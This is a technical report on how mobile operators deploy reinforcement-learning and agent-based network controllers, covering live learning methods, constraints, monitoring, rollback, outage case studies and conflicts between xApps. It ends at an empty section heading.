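In announcements in late 2026, mobile operators used "AI" to mean several different things. The clearest case of reinforcement learning with direct control is in Verizon's network. Ericsson reported in November 2026 that "fully autonomous, 24/7 closed-loop" programs in field deployment had raised download throughput by up to 8.9% and upload throughput by up to 8%. Ericsson names one of them, the Cell Shaper, and says elsewhere that it uses reinforcement learning to set the vertical tilt and horizontal width of antenna beams. Ericsson says a related product for remotely tilted antennas, also based on reinforcement learning, automates everything from data collection to the tilt itself.

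These are a vendor's figures, and "up to" means the best case. The announcement doesn't give the number of cells, the comparison used or the limits on the program's actions. Verizon plans to install Ericsson's controller nationwide in 2026, but the controller is a platform, so reinforcement learning won't necessarily run everywhere. Verizon will next test programs that detect faults and explain their causes. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) describes the rollout as a major step towards Verizon's goal of "Level 4" automation.

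Verizon also gives direct control to simpler software. A Samsung program, covered in TelecomTV's *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm’s RIC*, learns traffic patterns at each site and uses them to find a traffic threshold. It switches cells or transmission paths off when traffic is below the threshold and on again when traffic returns. Verizon reports average energy savings of 15% in field tests. Although the program learns the threshold, it acts through an ordinary rule that an engineer can read and check.

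Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes the company's best-known system, RAN Guardian, a group of agents that use Google's Gemini 2.5 language model. One agent searches public sources for upcoming events such as concerts, another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd, and a third reallocates capacity or adjusts settings. The company doesn't say it trained the system by reinforcement learning on network results. RAN Guardian also makes decisions much less often than a bandwidth estimator does, which leaves time for a person to review the important ones.

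According to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026), Deutsche Telekom is extending RAN Guardian from Germany to other countries, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia, and plans to deploy a broader system, MINDR, later in 2026. The company says RAN Guardian has cut the time needed to manage major events from hours to about a minute, a figure that measures staff time and speed but not service quality.

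How much these agents may do alone depends on the action. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* reports that a human team at the company reviews what the agents do, but that they may make most decisions themselves. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the company intends to keep human approval for critical changes even as its networks become more autonomous.

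| System | Type | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cell Shaper at Verizon | Reinforcement learning | Sets antenna beams continuously, on an unstated number of cells |
| Samsung energy saver at Verizon | Rule with a learned threshold | Switches cells and transmission paths off and on |
| RAN Guardian at Deutsche Telekom | Language-model agents | Makes most decisions alone; people approve critical changes |

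SoftBank and Ericsson Japan report that a system adjusting antenna beams every minute raised 5G download speeds by 24%, from 76.9 to 95.5 Mbps, during periods when traffic fluctuated sharply. Their announcement is harder to classify because IEEE ComSoc's *SoftBank and Ericsson-Japan achieve 24% 5G throughput improvement using AI-optimized Massive MIMO* credits AI without specifying a learning method.

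Many programs haven't reached this stage. In TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia notes that many companies claim to offer rApps, but only a few have shown successful production deployments that use the O-RAN interfaces. Operators were still testing the service covered in the article, a tool that lets engineers instruct a network in ordinary language.

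## Letting the controller keep learning after release

Once a policy controls live traffic, its decisions produce new data, including the results of actions the old controller never took. The operator can leave the policy unchanged, retrain it periodically on the new data, or let it update continuously.

| Approach | Policy in service | Time to absorb a lasting change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
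| Frozen | The version that passed the tests | Never | It slowly falls behind the network |
| Periodic retraining | A newly tested version every month or quarter | Weeks to months | The new version is worse than the old one |
| Continuous learning | A slightly different version after each update | Hours to months | Service gets worse while it learns |

### Freeze, retrain or keep updating

A frozen policy still reacts to the network, slowing down when delay grows and speeding up when capacity returns, but it always responds to the same readings in the same way. This works until the meaning of the readings changes, for example because a new generation of phones reports signal strength differently.

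The best argument for freezing the policy is that its test results stay valid. A canary release of 10,000 calls without a disaster bounds the disaster rate only for the policy that handled those calls. If the policy updates after every call, the 10,000 calls test 10,000 slightly different policies, none of which will handle the next call. Formal proofs have the same limitation, because each proof applies to one set of neural network weights.

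With periodic retraining, the operator can test each version before release, but has to repeat the tests every time. Microsoft's Teams estimator took about a week to train, and the final comparison took two more, so a new version would take at least three weeks even without shadow mode. The new records may also be less varied than the old ones, because a deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. The operator should keep the older records and continue to include a little randomness in the controller's logged choices.

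Continuous learning makes most sense when the network changes permanently faster than the operator can retrain the controller, or when sites differ so much that no shared policy suits them all. Busy evenings don't call for it, because the historical data already includes many of them. A one-off concert doesn't call for it either if the controller makes a decision every half hour, because the crowd will leave before the controller can learn much.

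An operator can also freeze only part of the controller. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, using controllers in which one neural network proposes plausible actions and another estimates their values to pick the best. They trained both networks on records, deleted the records, and continued training on simulated robots. Privacy rules could force a video-calling company to delete its records too. When the proposal network kept imitating recent actions, it lost most of what it had learned and the controllers' performance collapsed. When the team froze that network and updated only the value network, the controllers kept improving. Their final success rates on two groups of tasks were 85% and 71%, compared with 40% and 19% when imitation continued throughout.

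This kind of freezing limits the controller to actions resembling those in the original records, which an operator may welcome. The value estimates can still lead it to choose a bad one among them. The method also failed when the proposal network was too simple to represent several good actions for the same situation.

### Why performance drops when live learning begins

A good policy often gets worse when it starts learning from live experience. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to the value estimates that conservative Q-learning (CQL) produces. On a simulated robot task, CQL lost much of its offline performance as soon as live training began, then recovered as its estimates rose to a realistic scale.

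The link in the earlier example has two actions, hold and raise. Holding gives a reward of 1 per step and raising gives 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding forever gives a total discounted reward of 10, and raising forever gives 5.

1. CQL deliberately keeps its estimates low. Suppose it puts hold at 4 and raise at 2. The ranking is right, so the policy holds.
2. Live learning begins, and the policy tries raise once. The training target for raise is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1.
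3. Training moves the estimate for raise towards 4.1. If it passes 4 before training has corrected hold, the policy switches to raise and its reward halves.
4. Most new data now comes from raise, so hold gets corrected more slowly. The policy switches back only when the estimate for hold overtakes the one for raise.

Hold's target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so hold would stay ahead if training corrected both estimates at the same speed, but neural networks don't correct them that evenly. The low scale makes the mistake possible. If hold's estimate is q, the target for raise is 0.5 + 0.9q, which is higher than q only when q is below 5. With hold at its true value of 10, the target for raise would be 9.5, and the update would not make the policy switch.

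Nakamoto and colleagues also tested implicit Q-learning, the method Microsoft extended for Teams. It avoided this early collapse but improved slowly.

### Calibrated Q-learning

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning or Cal-QL, stops CQL from pushing estimates below a realistic level. CQL's penalty lowers Q(s, a) for the actions the policy prefers. Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) in that part of the penalty with:

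max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) )

Here V_ref(s) is the return that a reference policy, usually the incumbent, obtains from state s. Lowering Q below V_ref does not reduce the penalty any further. The engineer can calculate V_ref by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each state in the records, without estimating the value of any untried action. The estimates are "calibrated" if, in every recorded state, the policy's average estimated value is at least V_ref.

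If the incumbent on the two-action link averaged 0.8 per step, V_ref is 8, and the penalty can no longer push the estimated value of hold below 8. When that estimate is 8, the target for raise is at most 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, so the policy keeps holding.

Cal-QL doesn't prevent every drop in performance. A third action that earns 0.9 per step would have a target of 0.9 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.1, so the policy could briefly choose it over hold even though it is worse. The policy would still do better than the incumbent, which is all that calibration guarantees. Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network can't satisfy the condition in every state. Cal-QL still beat the best existing methods on 9 of 11 simulated robot and navigation tasks.

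A simpler precaution is to let the policy collect live data for a while before training resumes. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), a warm-up of 5,000 steps kept the value estimates from spiralling downwards at the start of live training. Without it, performance was worse or much less consistent in three test environments. An operator that has released a frozen policy in stages already has this data, because the policy has handled thousands of live calls.

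### Protect the policy or the old records?

Live-learning methods that work well on one task can fail on another. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing the policy's average return before live learning with the average return in the records. Live learning should protect whichever is better, the policy or the records.

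If the offline-trained policy performs better than the behavior in the records, the engineer should warm up first or keep the conservative penalty, and can leave out the old records. If it performs worse, the engineer should keep training on the records, for example by drawing half of each batch from them and half from live experience. Offline training can produce a policy worse than its data, as happened with one method in Ericsson's handover study.

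Li and colleagues split the result of live learning into three parts:

best performance = starting level + stability + plasticity

The starting level is the higher of the two averages. Stability is the largest drop below that level, written as a negative number, and plasticity is the rise from the lowest point to the highest. Suppose the policy starts at 70 and the records average 60. During learning, performance falls to 55 and later reaches 85. The starting level, stability and plasticity add up to 70 − 15 + 30 = 85. The policy would look successful if judged only by its final score, but a network's users would have experienced the 15-point drop.

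The team tested the idea on 21 combinations of simulated task and data set, with three offline training methods each:

| Better before live learning | Protecting the policy won | No clear difference | Keeping the records won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Records | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The outcome matched the prediction in 45 of 63 cases and was the opposite in three. The predictions were accurate when one side was clearly better, but right in only two of the eight cases where the sides were about equal.

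A network operator's situation may well match that middle row. Microsoft's new estimator, for example, had almost the same average quality scores as the incumbent. Averages also don't measure how well the data cover different network conditions. Records from a mediocre controller can be the only evidence of what happens on rare, slow links, so leaving them out because the policy has a higher average could be a mistake.

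### How long the drop lasts

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured recovery directly. Its method, HiP3, trains a pool of cautious to adventurous policies offline, then chooses one at each live step and updates only that one. The recovery tests used two simulated robots, each with two sets of records. Half the tests kept the original conditions and half changed the gravity, friction, noise and rewards. Each test was run three times, for a total of 24 runs.

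Every run got worse before it got better. The median run was back at its starting score after 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps and all 24 within 38,000. Here is what those numbers of decisions would mean for one network controller:

| Decisions | One call, every 60 ms | One cell, every 300 s | One cell, every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (median) | 12 minutes | 42 days | 250 days |
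| 20,000 | 20 minutes | 69 days | 417 days |
| 38,000 (slowest run) | 38 minutes | 132 days | 2.2 years |

These figures illustrate how much the decision interval matters, but they aren't forecasts of recovery on a network. One robot needed between 6,000 and 18,000 steps and the other between 10,000 and 38,000, so even two similar simulations differ considerably. HiP3 also made 15 training updates per step, which is a lot to fit into 60 milliseconds on a phone. In 12 minutes of one call, the policy learns mostly from a single link, so it might recover on that link and still do badly on the next. "Recovery" here means the first time the score returned to its starting level, so the score could have fallen again afterwards.

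The same study suggests that calibration helps less when conditions change. Cal-QL's average drop was 3.4 in the original conditions and 13.4 in the altered ones. This makes sense because Cal-QL takes its reference values from the old records. An operator who turns on live learning because the network has changed would be in the situation where calibration seems to help less.

Learning across many cells shortens the calendar time. If 1,000 cells share one policy, pool their results and each make a decision every 300 seconds, they make 12,000 decisions in an hour. One cell would take about 42 days to make as many. But pooling may not reduce the number of poor decisions, because the total is 1,000 cell-hours of learning either way.

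An hour of pooled data is also less informative than it looks. It covers one time of day, and each cell gets only 12 decisions, so an offset that moves 1 dB at a time can't explore much of its range. Every cell also gets the deteriorating policy at once, leaving none for comparison. A more sensible approach would be to let an updated copy control 20 cells and keep the frozen policy on the other 980. The 20 cells would produce 12,000 decisions in 50 hours. The HiP3 study similarly recommends keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

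### Learning under a constraint

Exploration adds its own risk to the initial drop. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer gives the learner a reward to maximise and a separate cost that must stay below a limit. A common way to combine them is with a multiplier, λ:

maximise: total reward − λ · (average cost − limit)

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (measured cost − limit) )

The multiplier λ grows when the cost is above the limit, which makes the learner give the cost more weight, and shrinks when the cost is below it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes. With η = 0.1, a limit of 0.6 seconds and a measured delay of 0.75 seconds, λ rises from 0.01 to 0.025. Because λ reacts only after users have experienced the delay, the method aims to meet the limit once learning has settled.

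Liu, Choi and Han's *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* describes SafeSlicing, a 2021 prototype that uses this approach to divide radio capacity, bandwidth and computing power among network slices. The aim was to use as few resources as possible while keeping each slice's average delay at or below 0.6 seconds. (The printed formula reverses the inequality for delay, presumably a misprint.) The slices together could use at most 80% of each resource.

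SafeSlicing handles delay with a multiplier because delay depends on how the network responds. The limit of 80% of capacity depends only on the action, so a second neural network converts each of the policy's proposals into an allocation within that limit. Cutting excessive proposals back to 80% would turn many different proposals into the same action, and the policy would learn little from trying them. Without any conversion, proposals ranged from about 20% to 260% of capacity.

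The team trained the policy in a simulator and continued on a small laboratory 4G network with three phones. Delay rose when the policy moved to the real equipment. After 100 episodes of further learning, the results were:

| | SafeSlicing | Another multiplier method | Fixed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used | 34.3% | 42.8% | 47.1% |
| Average delay | 0.60 s | 0.70 s | 0.71 s |
| Decisions over the 80% limit | 0% | 12.7% | 12.4% |

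SafeSlicing is designed to respect the capacity limit throughout learning, although a trained neural network can't guarantee this the way a fixed rule in ordinary software could. It met the delay limit only at the end of learning, with no margin. Each episode represents a day of 96 decisions, so 100 episodes on a live network would take more than three months, and service agreements would be at risk for part of that time. Liu and colleagues didn't test it on a live service.

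### A budget for losses

An operator can instead limit how much worse the learner's service may be than the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent averages 4.0 per call on a quality scale from 1 to 5, and the operator accepts a loss of 1%. The learner's average over all its calls so far must then stay above 3.96.

In the worst case, an exploratory call scores 1 and uses up 2.96 points of the budget. Each call under the incumbent adds back 0.04 points on average, so it takes 74 of them to offset one such exploratory call. If exploratory calls score higher, the learner can explore more often.

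Unlike a multiplier, the budget restricts exploration before harm occurs. It works only if the assumed worst case is realistic and the operator knows how the incumbent controller would be performing, which requires a comparison group. A single total could also let the learner spend the whole budget on callers with slow links, so each important group should have its own budget.

### Keeping every action inside a permitted set

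Projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a learner called RLPD-GX. If a handover learner proposes an offset of +8 dB and the limit is +6 dB, the software applies and records +6 dB. Training targets also exclude actions forbidden in the next state, so a high estimate for +8 dB can't inflate the value of actions that lead to that state.

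The paper proves that repeated updates of this kind converge. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, one update reduces the difference to at most 99, and further updates bring both sets closer to the best values achievable with permitted actions. The proof applies to exact updates, not to neural networks trained on samples.

The work appeared at a conference in July 2026 under a new title, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026). The method is "provably safe" only in the narrow sense that every action obeys the rule from the start of learning. Someone has to supply that rule, and the proof doesn't show that obeying it protects users. For example, RLPD-GX will allow +6 dB even on a boundary where that setting drops calls.

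In the published algorithm, the policy still moves towards the action with the highest estimated value, even if that action is forbidden and the software never applies it. Live experience therefore can't directly correct that estimate. If the policy overestimates the value of +8 dB, it could keep proposing it, and the software would keep applying +6 dB even if 0 dB were best. RLPD-GX uses the lowest of several estimates, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

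The main tests of RLPD-GX used 26 Atari video games. Its average score was 3.02 on a scale where a human player scores 1. That is 45% higher than earlier methods that combine records with live learning. Breakout alone accounts for about a quarter of the average, because RLPD-GX scored 20 on it. These results are weak evidence of how RLPD-GX would perform on networks, where the permitted actions are much harder to define than in a game.

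### Learning which settings are safe

In a cloud radio access network, much of the base station's processing runs on shared servers, and the operator has to decide how much computing power each part gets. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents COL, a method that searches for the permitted set itself, meaning all the settings that meet the operator's requirements with at least a chosen probability.

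The software begins by observing the network without intervening. An engineer supplies a diagram of which variables influence which others (220 variables and 367 links in this case), and the software uses it to separate the effect of each setting from the effects of traffic and other factors. It then estimates the probability that each possible setting will meet the requirements, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

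Next, COL tries new settings, but only those whose estimated probability, minus a margin for uncertainty, meets a required level. If that level is 80%, a setting with an estimate of 93% qualifies with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 20. Among the qualifying settings, COL picks the one with the most uncertainty per unit of cost. Each result narrows the margins for nearby settings, so more settings qualify. COL stops when it has used up a fixed cost budget.

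In a simple simulation with two settings, COL tried about 6 unsafe combinations before it converged, while two standard constrained learners tried more than 60,000 each. The comparison is uneven because those learners were looking for a policy that uses few resources, while COL was mapping which combinations are safe. Hammar and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison on their 5G test network, where 60,000 trials would have taken at least 250 hours.

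The test network had four base stations with simulated radio links. In one experiment, COL adjusted computing power while keeping throughput above 5 megabits per second and power consumption below 95 watts. In another, it adjusted the threshold difference in load at which one cell hands a phone to its neighbour. The initial 168 hours of observation covered the full range of this threshold, and all the trials shown stayed within the safe range. For computing power, the observations covered only 0.6 to 1.0 processor cores, although the possible range was 0.3 to 3, and COL had to try several unsafe settings. The method therefore also needs varied records, which a live network whose settings never change would not provide.

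COL's guarantee applies during learning as well as at the end, but the tests used undemanding levels, requiring a 70% probability that every setting in the estimated region would meet the requirements at least 80% of the time. A setting could therefore count as safe and still fail one time in five. An operator could set stricter levels, but COL would then explore more slowly.

The guarantee also assumes that the network doesn't change. When the simulated load grew over time, the number of unsafe trials rose from 6 to about 20, and the region COL could identify was a quarter as large. Hammar and colleagues suggest running COL on a test network or digital twin to avoid affecting users, and then using the resulting region to limit a learned controller. This could supply the rule that RLPD-GX needs, but nobody has reported testing the combination on a live network.

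## Monitoring the controller and taking control back

A policy that passed every test can get worse in service, whether it is frozen or still learning. Lu and colleagues therefore say that a production network needs, among other things, runtime monitoring and rollback (a return to an earlier version or controller).

### What to watch, and how soon it shows

| Signal | Example of a warning | Bandwidth estimator | Handover controller |
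|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Many readings outside the training range | Minutes | Half an hour |
| Actions | More settings stuck at a limit | Minutes | Hours |
| Fallback use | The fallback runs 20% of the time, up from 3% | Minutes | A day |
| Measured outcomes | More freezes or dropped connections | Hours | Days to weeks |
| Reported outcomes | More poor ratings or complaints | Weeks | Weeks |

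These times are rough estimates for a service with a million calls a day and a network of 1,000 cells. The early signals are the hardest to interpret because unfamiliar inputs may do no harm. A rise in dropped connections is certainly harmful, but it takes longer to confirm.

Fallback use needs its own alarm because a good fallback can hide a failing learned controller. If the fallback runs far more often but service stays the same, the controller has got worse and the fallback is compensating. A sudden drop in fallback use to zero is also suspicious, since the monitor may have stopped working.

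An alarm on the controller's inputs should depend on the size of a change, because with a million calls a day even a trivial change is statistically significant. For example, the alarm could sound when more than 3% of live readings fall outside the range that held 99% of readings in training.

### Detecting a slow decline

Suppose the new controller handles 95% of those million calls, and a randomly chosen 5% stay on the incumbent as a control group. At release, video freezes in 4.0% of calls under the new controller and 4.4% under the incumbent, a gap of −0.40 percentage points. Each day, the operator updates a running total:

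total today = max( 0, total yesterday + gap today − usual gap − 0.05 )

Engineers call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Small losses add up over many days, while the allowance of 0.05 stops ordinary variation from doing the same. The alarm sounds when the total passes 0.5. In this example, the new controller loses 0.01 points of its advantage each day, while an unrelated upgrade reduces freezes for everyone:

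| Day | New controller | Incumbent | Gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00% | 4.40% | −0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.95% | 4.30% | −0.35 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.90% | 4.20% | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 3.85% | 4.10% | −0.25 | 0.55 |

The alarm sounds on day 15. Without the control group, the operator would have seen the new controller's freeze rate fall and concluded that nothing was wrong.

The table leaves out random variation, which would move the daily gap by about 0.1 points, mostly because the control group has only 50,000 calls a day. With that much variation, the rule gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years, if the variation is independent from day to day.

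At the original gap, about 200 calls in the control group freeze each day that would not have frozen under the new controller. A 1% group would cut that to 40 but double the daily variation. With the allowance and threshold doubled to match, the alarm would sound on day 24.

The alarm shows that the advantage is shrinking, but not why. The upgrade might have helped the incumbent more. On shared links, where a whole region is the better control group, a change in congestion can also affect the advantage.

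### Why handing control back can fail

After a year in reserve, the incumbent may no longer work properly. For example, it may read a counter that a software update has renamed, or have no settings for a new frequency band.

The network may also have adapted to the new controller. Suppose the learned controller keeps the busiest cell in a district at 85% load, where the incumbent would have let it reach 105%. Planners see no overload and postpone new equipment. After traffic grows by 10%, the cell runs at 93.5% load under the learned controller, but rolling back to the incumbent would immediately overload it at 115.5%.

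People lose practice too. An engineer who once adjusted offsets every week may not have touched one for two years when the alarm sounds.

Permanently keeping a control group of 5% of calls on the incumbent controller helps with maintenance, because any fault in the incumbent shows up in those calls. It doesn't test what happens when the other 95% move back at once. To test that, an operator could return one region to the incumbent for a day every few months and have the engineers on duty carry out the switch.

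Rollback commands also have to reach the equipment. In Canada's largest recent outage, they had to travel over the network that had failed.

### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks for about a day. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services. The official review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), traces the failure to the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade, when staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed on. Within minutes, the excess routing information crashed the core routers, which carried traffic for both networks.

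Rogers initially rated the upgrade "High" risk. Its risk algorithm counted earlier successes in the upgrade's favor, so by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to "Low" and staff didn't need laboratory tests, extra scrutiny or approval from higher up. But five successes are weak evidence. Even if every phase had carried the same risk, a failure rate of up to 45% would be consistent with them at 95% confidence. The earlier phases also hadn't removed this filter. An operator releasing a learned controller would make the same mistake by treating good results with offsets between −2 and +2 dB as evidence that −6 dB is safe.

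The most important missing safeguard was a limit on how much routing data the core routers would accept, which could have prevented the crash. Recovery was slow for other reasons:

- The management network, which engineers use to reach equipment remotely, ran over the failed core. Rogers had to send people to the sites.
- Staff used Rogers phones and internet connections, so they had trouble reaching each other until the company distributed SIM cards from other operators.
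- Engineers couldn't read the routers' error logs at first, and had made several changes in the same maintenance window. They initially concentrated on the wrong routers and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Rogers had also not configured automatic rollback, which restores a router's old settings if an engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Xona Partners found it unclear whether rollback would have helped. It is still a good design for a learned controller, because the equipment can restore its old settings without an outside command. For example, a base station could return to its default offset whenever it has received nothing from the controller for an hour.

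### Fallbacks in a dental trial

Records of prepared fallbacks being used are rare, and one of them comes from outside networking. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, a reinforcement learner used data from a toothbrush with sensors to decide whether to send each participant a prompt. It updated its policy every week using all participants' results. The trial enrolled 79 people and ran from September 2023 to July 2024.

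The team had prepared three fallbacks, and software triggered all of them:

| Fault | Fallback | Use during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The phone can't get a new schedule of prompts | Follow the last schedule received | 4 days, 23 or 24 people each day |
| The server can't build a schedule | Decide each prompt with a coin toss | 3 days, 7 cases in all |
| Data is missing or malformed | Store it, but don't learn from it | 8 days, 1 person each day |

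The first fallback worked because every morning the server sent the phones a schedule covering up to 70 days, even though the next day's schedule was meant to replace it. When the server went down for two days in November and again in January, the phones already had instructions.

All of these faults were in the software and data around the learner, such as a crashed server or an unreadable database, so the trial offers no evidence about detecting a bad policy. Another fault ruined the data of seven participants despite the fallbacks. Trella and colleagues judge the fallbacks worthwhile because they avoided improvised changes during the trial, but don't measure whether the fallbacks improved participants' brushing.

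A network would need different fallbacks. Deciding by coin toss whether to send a toothbrushing reminder is harmless, but setting a handover offset that way is not. Keeping the last value would work for several hours with an offset, but a bandwidth estimate can be out of date within a second.

### Amazon, October 2025

In the Oralytics trial, fallbacks handled failures in the software around the learner, but at Amazon, automation built for resilience caused an outage. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the outage, in the company's Northern Virginia region, lasted more than 14 hours.

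DynamoDB is a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan of addresses, and three independent copies of another, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then met unusually long delays.
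2. The Planner kept producing plans, and another Enactor put a much newer one into effect.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, as it was designed to do. This removed every address for the service.

The empty record also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The repair took a little over two and a half hours, partly because some of their tools depended on the database.

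Other systems then failed. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers had so much work waiting that each task expired before it could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Later, automatic health checks failed on working machines because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. In response, the failover software took healthy capacity out of service, until engineers switched the software off.

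AWS lacked a check at the moment DNS records were written, protection against applying an incorrect plan, and a limit on how much capacity failover could remove. It disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could add the first two safeguards, and said it was adding the third.

That limit would be useful for learned controllers too. If a faulty data feed makes every cell's readings look unfamiliar, the monitor could switch 1,000 cells to the fallback at once. A cap of 50 cells every ten minutes would give engineers time to notice the fault. But a necessary rollback of all 1,000 cells would take over three hours, so a person must be able to override the cap.

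Both companies' outages show the need for independent limits, an access path that survives the failure, and a recovery procedure that people have practised. Neither outage is known to have involved reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence of how often learned controllers fail. But a learned controller needs these safeguards at least as much, because engineers can't read its rule to find out what it will do next.

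### When two controllers undo each other's work

Each of Amazon's Enactors worked as designed, and the fault appeared only when two of them overlapped. Mobile networks face a similar problem when several xApps, often from different vendors, control the same cells.

*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) gives the O-RAN Alliance's classification of conflicts between apps. In a direct conflict, two apps try to change the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same part of the network's operation. In an implicit conflict, apps with different goals harm each other's results in a way that isn't obvious. Software can spot a direct conflict by comparing requests before carrying them out. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) points out that indirect conflicts show up only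 afterwards, in the network's performance.

In a hypothetical example of an indirect conflict, two cells cover the same area, and each can carry 100 Mbps. Cell B is always on, while cell A can sleep. Together, 60 users generate 60 Mbps of traffic.

- Every 15 minutes, an energy-saving app puts A to sleep if B could carry all the traffic at under 65% load. It wakes A if B passes 75%.
- Every minute, a load-balancing app evens out the load if the two cells differ by more than 20 percentage points. Steering users to a sleeping cell wakes it.

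By itself, the energy app would put A to sleep and leave it asleep, with B at 60%, while the load balancer would keep both cells at 30%. When both apps run, the energy app puts A to sleep, which moves 30 users to B. Within a minute, the load balancer detects that B is at 60% and A is at 0%, wakes A and moves 30 users back. This cycle repeats four times an hour, causing 240 handovers. A sleeps for at most four minutes of each hour, so the network saves almost no energy.

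Neither app's log shows a fault, because one app records four successful switch-offs an hour and the other records four successful corrections. A monitor that counts how often one app reverses another's change would detect the loop on the first day.

The simplest fix is to agree on the order in which the apps act. Juniper, a network equipment vendor, describes a design in which a traffic-steering app must move a cell's users to neighbouring cells before the energy app can switch that cell off. In the example, the load balancer would also have to ignore A while A is asleep, unless B passed 75%.

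### Conflict mitigation in open radio networks

Researchers have proposed more general methods. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, review several of them and add one of their own, triage. Applied to the two cells, the main options would work like this:

| Method | How it works | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The higher-ranked app wins | If energy ranks higher, A stays asleep |
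| Compatibility check | The operator profiles apps first and runs only those that conflict little | The operator might reject the pair |
| Scheduling | Apps take turns | Energy saving at night, balancing by day |
| Compromise | Software picks a value acceptable to as many apps as possible | Little help, since A is either on or off |
| Digital twin | A simulator tries each action first | Finds the loop only if it simulates both apps' next moves |
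| Triage | Software tolerates a conflict, waits or intervenes | Waits briefly, then intervenes when the loop persists |

Compatibility scores can be misleading. PACIFISTA, a profiling tool, estimates how much two apps' actions would differ but doesn't predict the effect on network performance, according to *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026). When Wadud and colleagues used scores of this type on four simulated apps, load balancing and energy saving had the lowest conflict score of any conflicting pair, at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest was 0.241. So a low score wouldn't rule out a loop like the one above.

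Their triage method intervenes only when the expected net benefit is clearly positive. It achieved 3.9 times as much net benefit per intervention as always intervening. But it intervened in only a fifth of conflicts, so its average benefit over all conflicts was lower, at 0.027 compared with 0.034. Intervening whenever the expected net benefit was positive had a higher average than both, at 0.047.

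A later version, which Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) present in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, accounts for uncertainty. They simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, with one app raising transmission power for coverage and another lowering it to save energy. The software predicts the weakest signal after both changes, giving a range of 3.36 dB either way based on past errors. It allows both changes if even the low end meets the operator's minimum, and intervenes if even the high end falls short. Otherwise, it holds back the power cut for up to two half-second cycles before intervening.

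| Policy | Throughput | Energy used | Signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.4 Mbps | 4,513 J | 92.8% |
| Coverage app always wins | 76.8 Mbps | 4,426 J | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.2 Mbps | 4,396 J | 58.2% |

Triage did best on all three measures, but the signal was too weak at 58% of decisions. The paper's "statistical safety guarantee" limits only the chance of wrongly letting a conflict through, and the software let through 4.8% of conflicts. The claimed 30% reduction in interventions excludes the times the software held back a power cut. Counting those, the reduction is under 5%.

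Triage had far fewer weak signals than always letting the coverage app win, which is puzzling. When the coverage app always wins, the software blocks every conflicting power cut. Triage lets some of those cuts through, so under the same conditions it should leave signals no stronger. Wadud and colleagues don't explain this result.

There is little evidence from real equipment about conflicts between controllers. Earlier studies listed in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) used calculations, simulations, or laboratory networks with one to three phones. An operator adding a second learned controller should therefore treat the combination as a new controller and test both together in shadow mode and a canary release, even if each has already passed those tests alone.

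## What laws and standards ask of an operator

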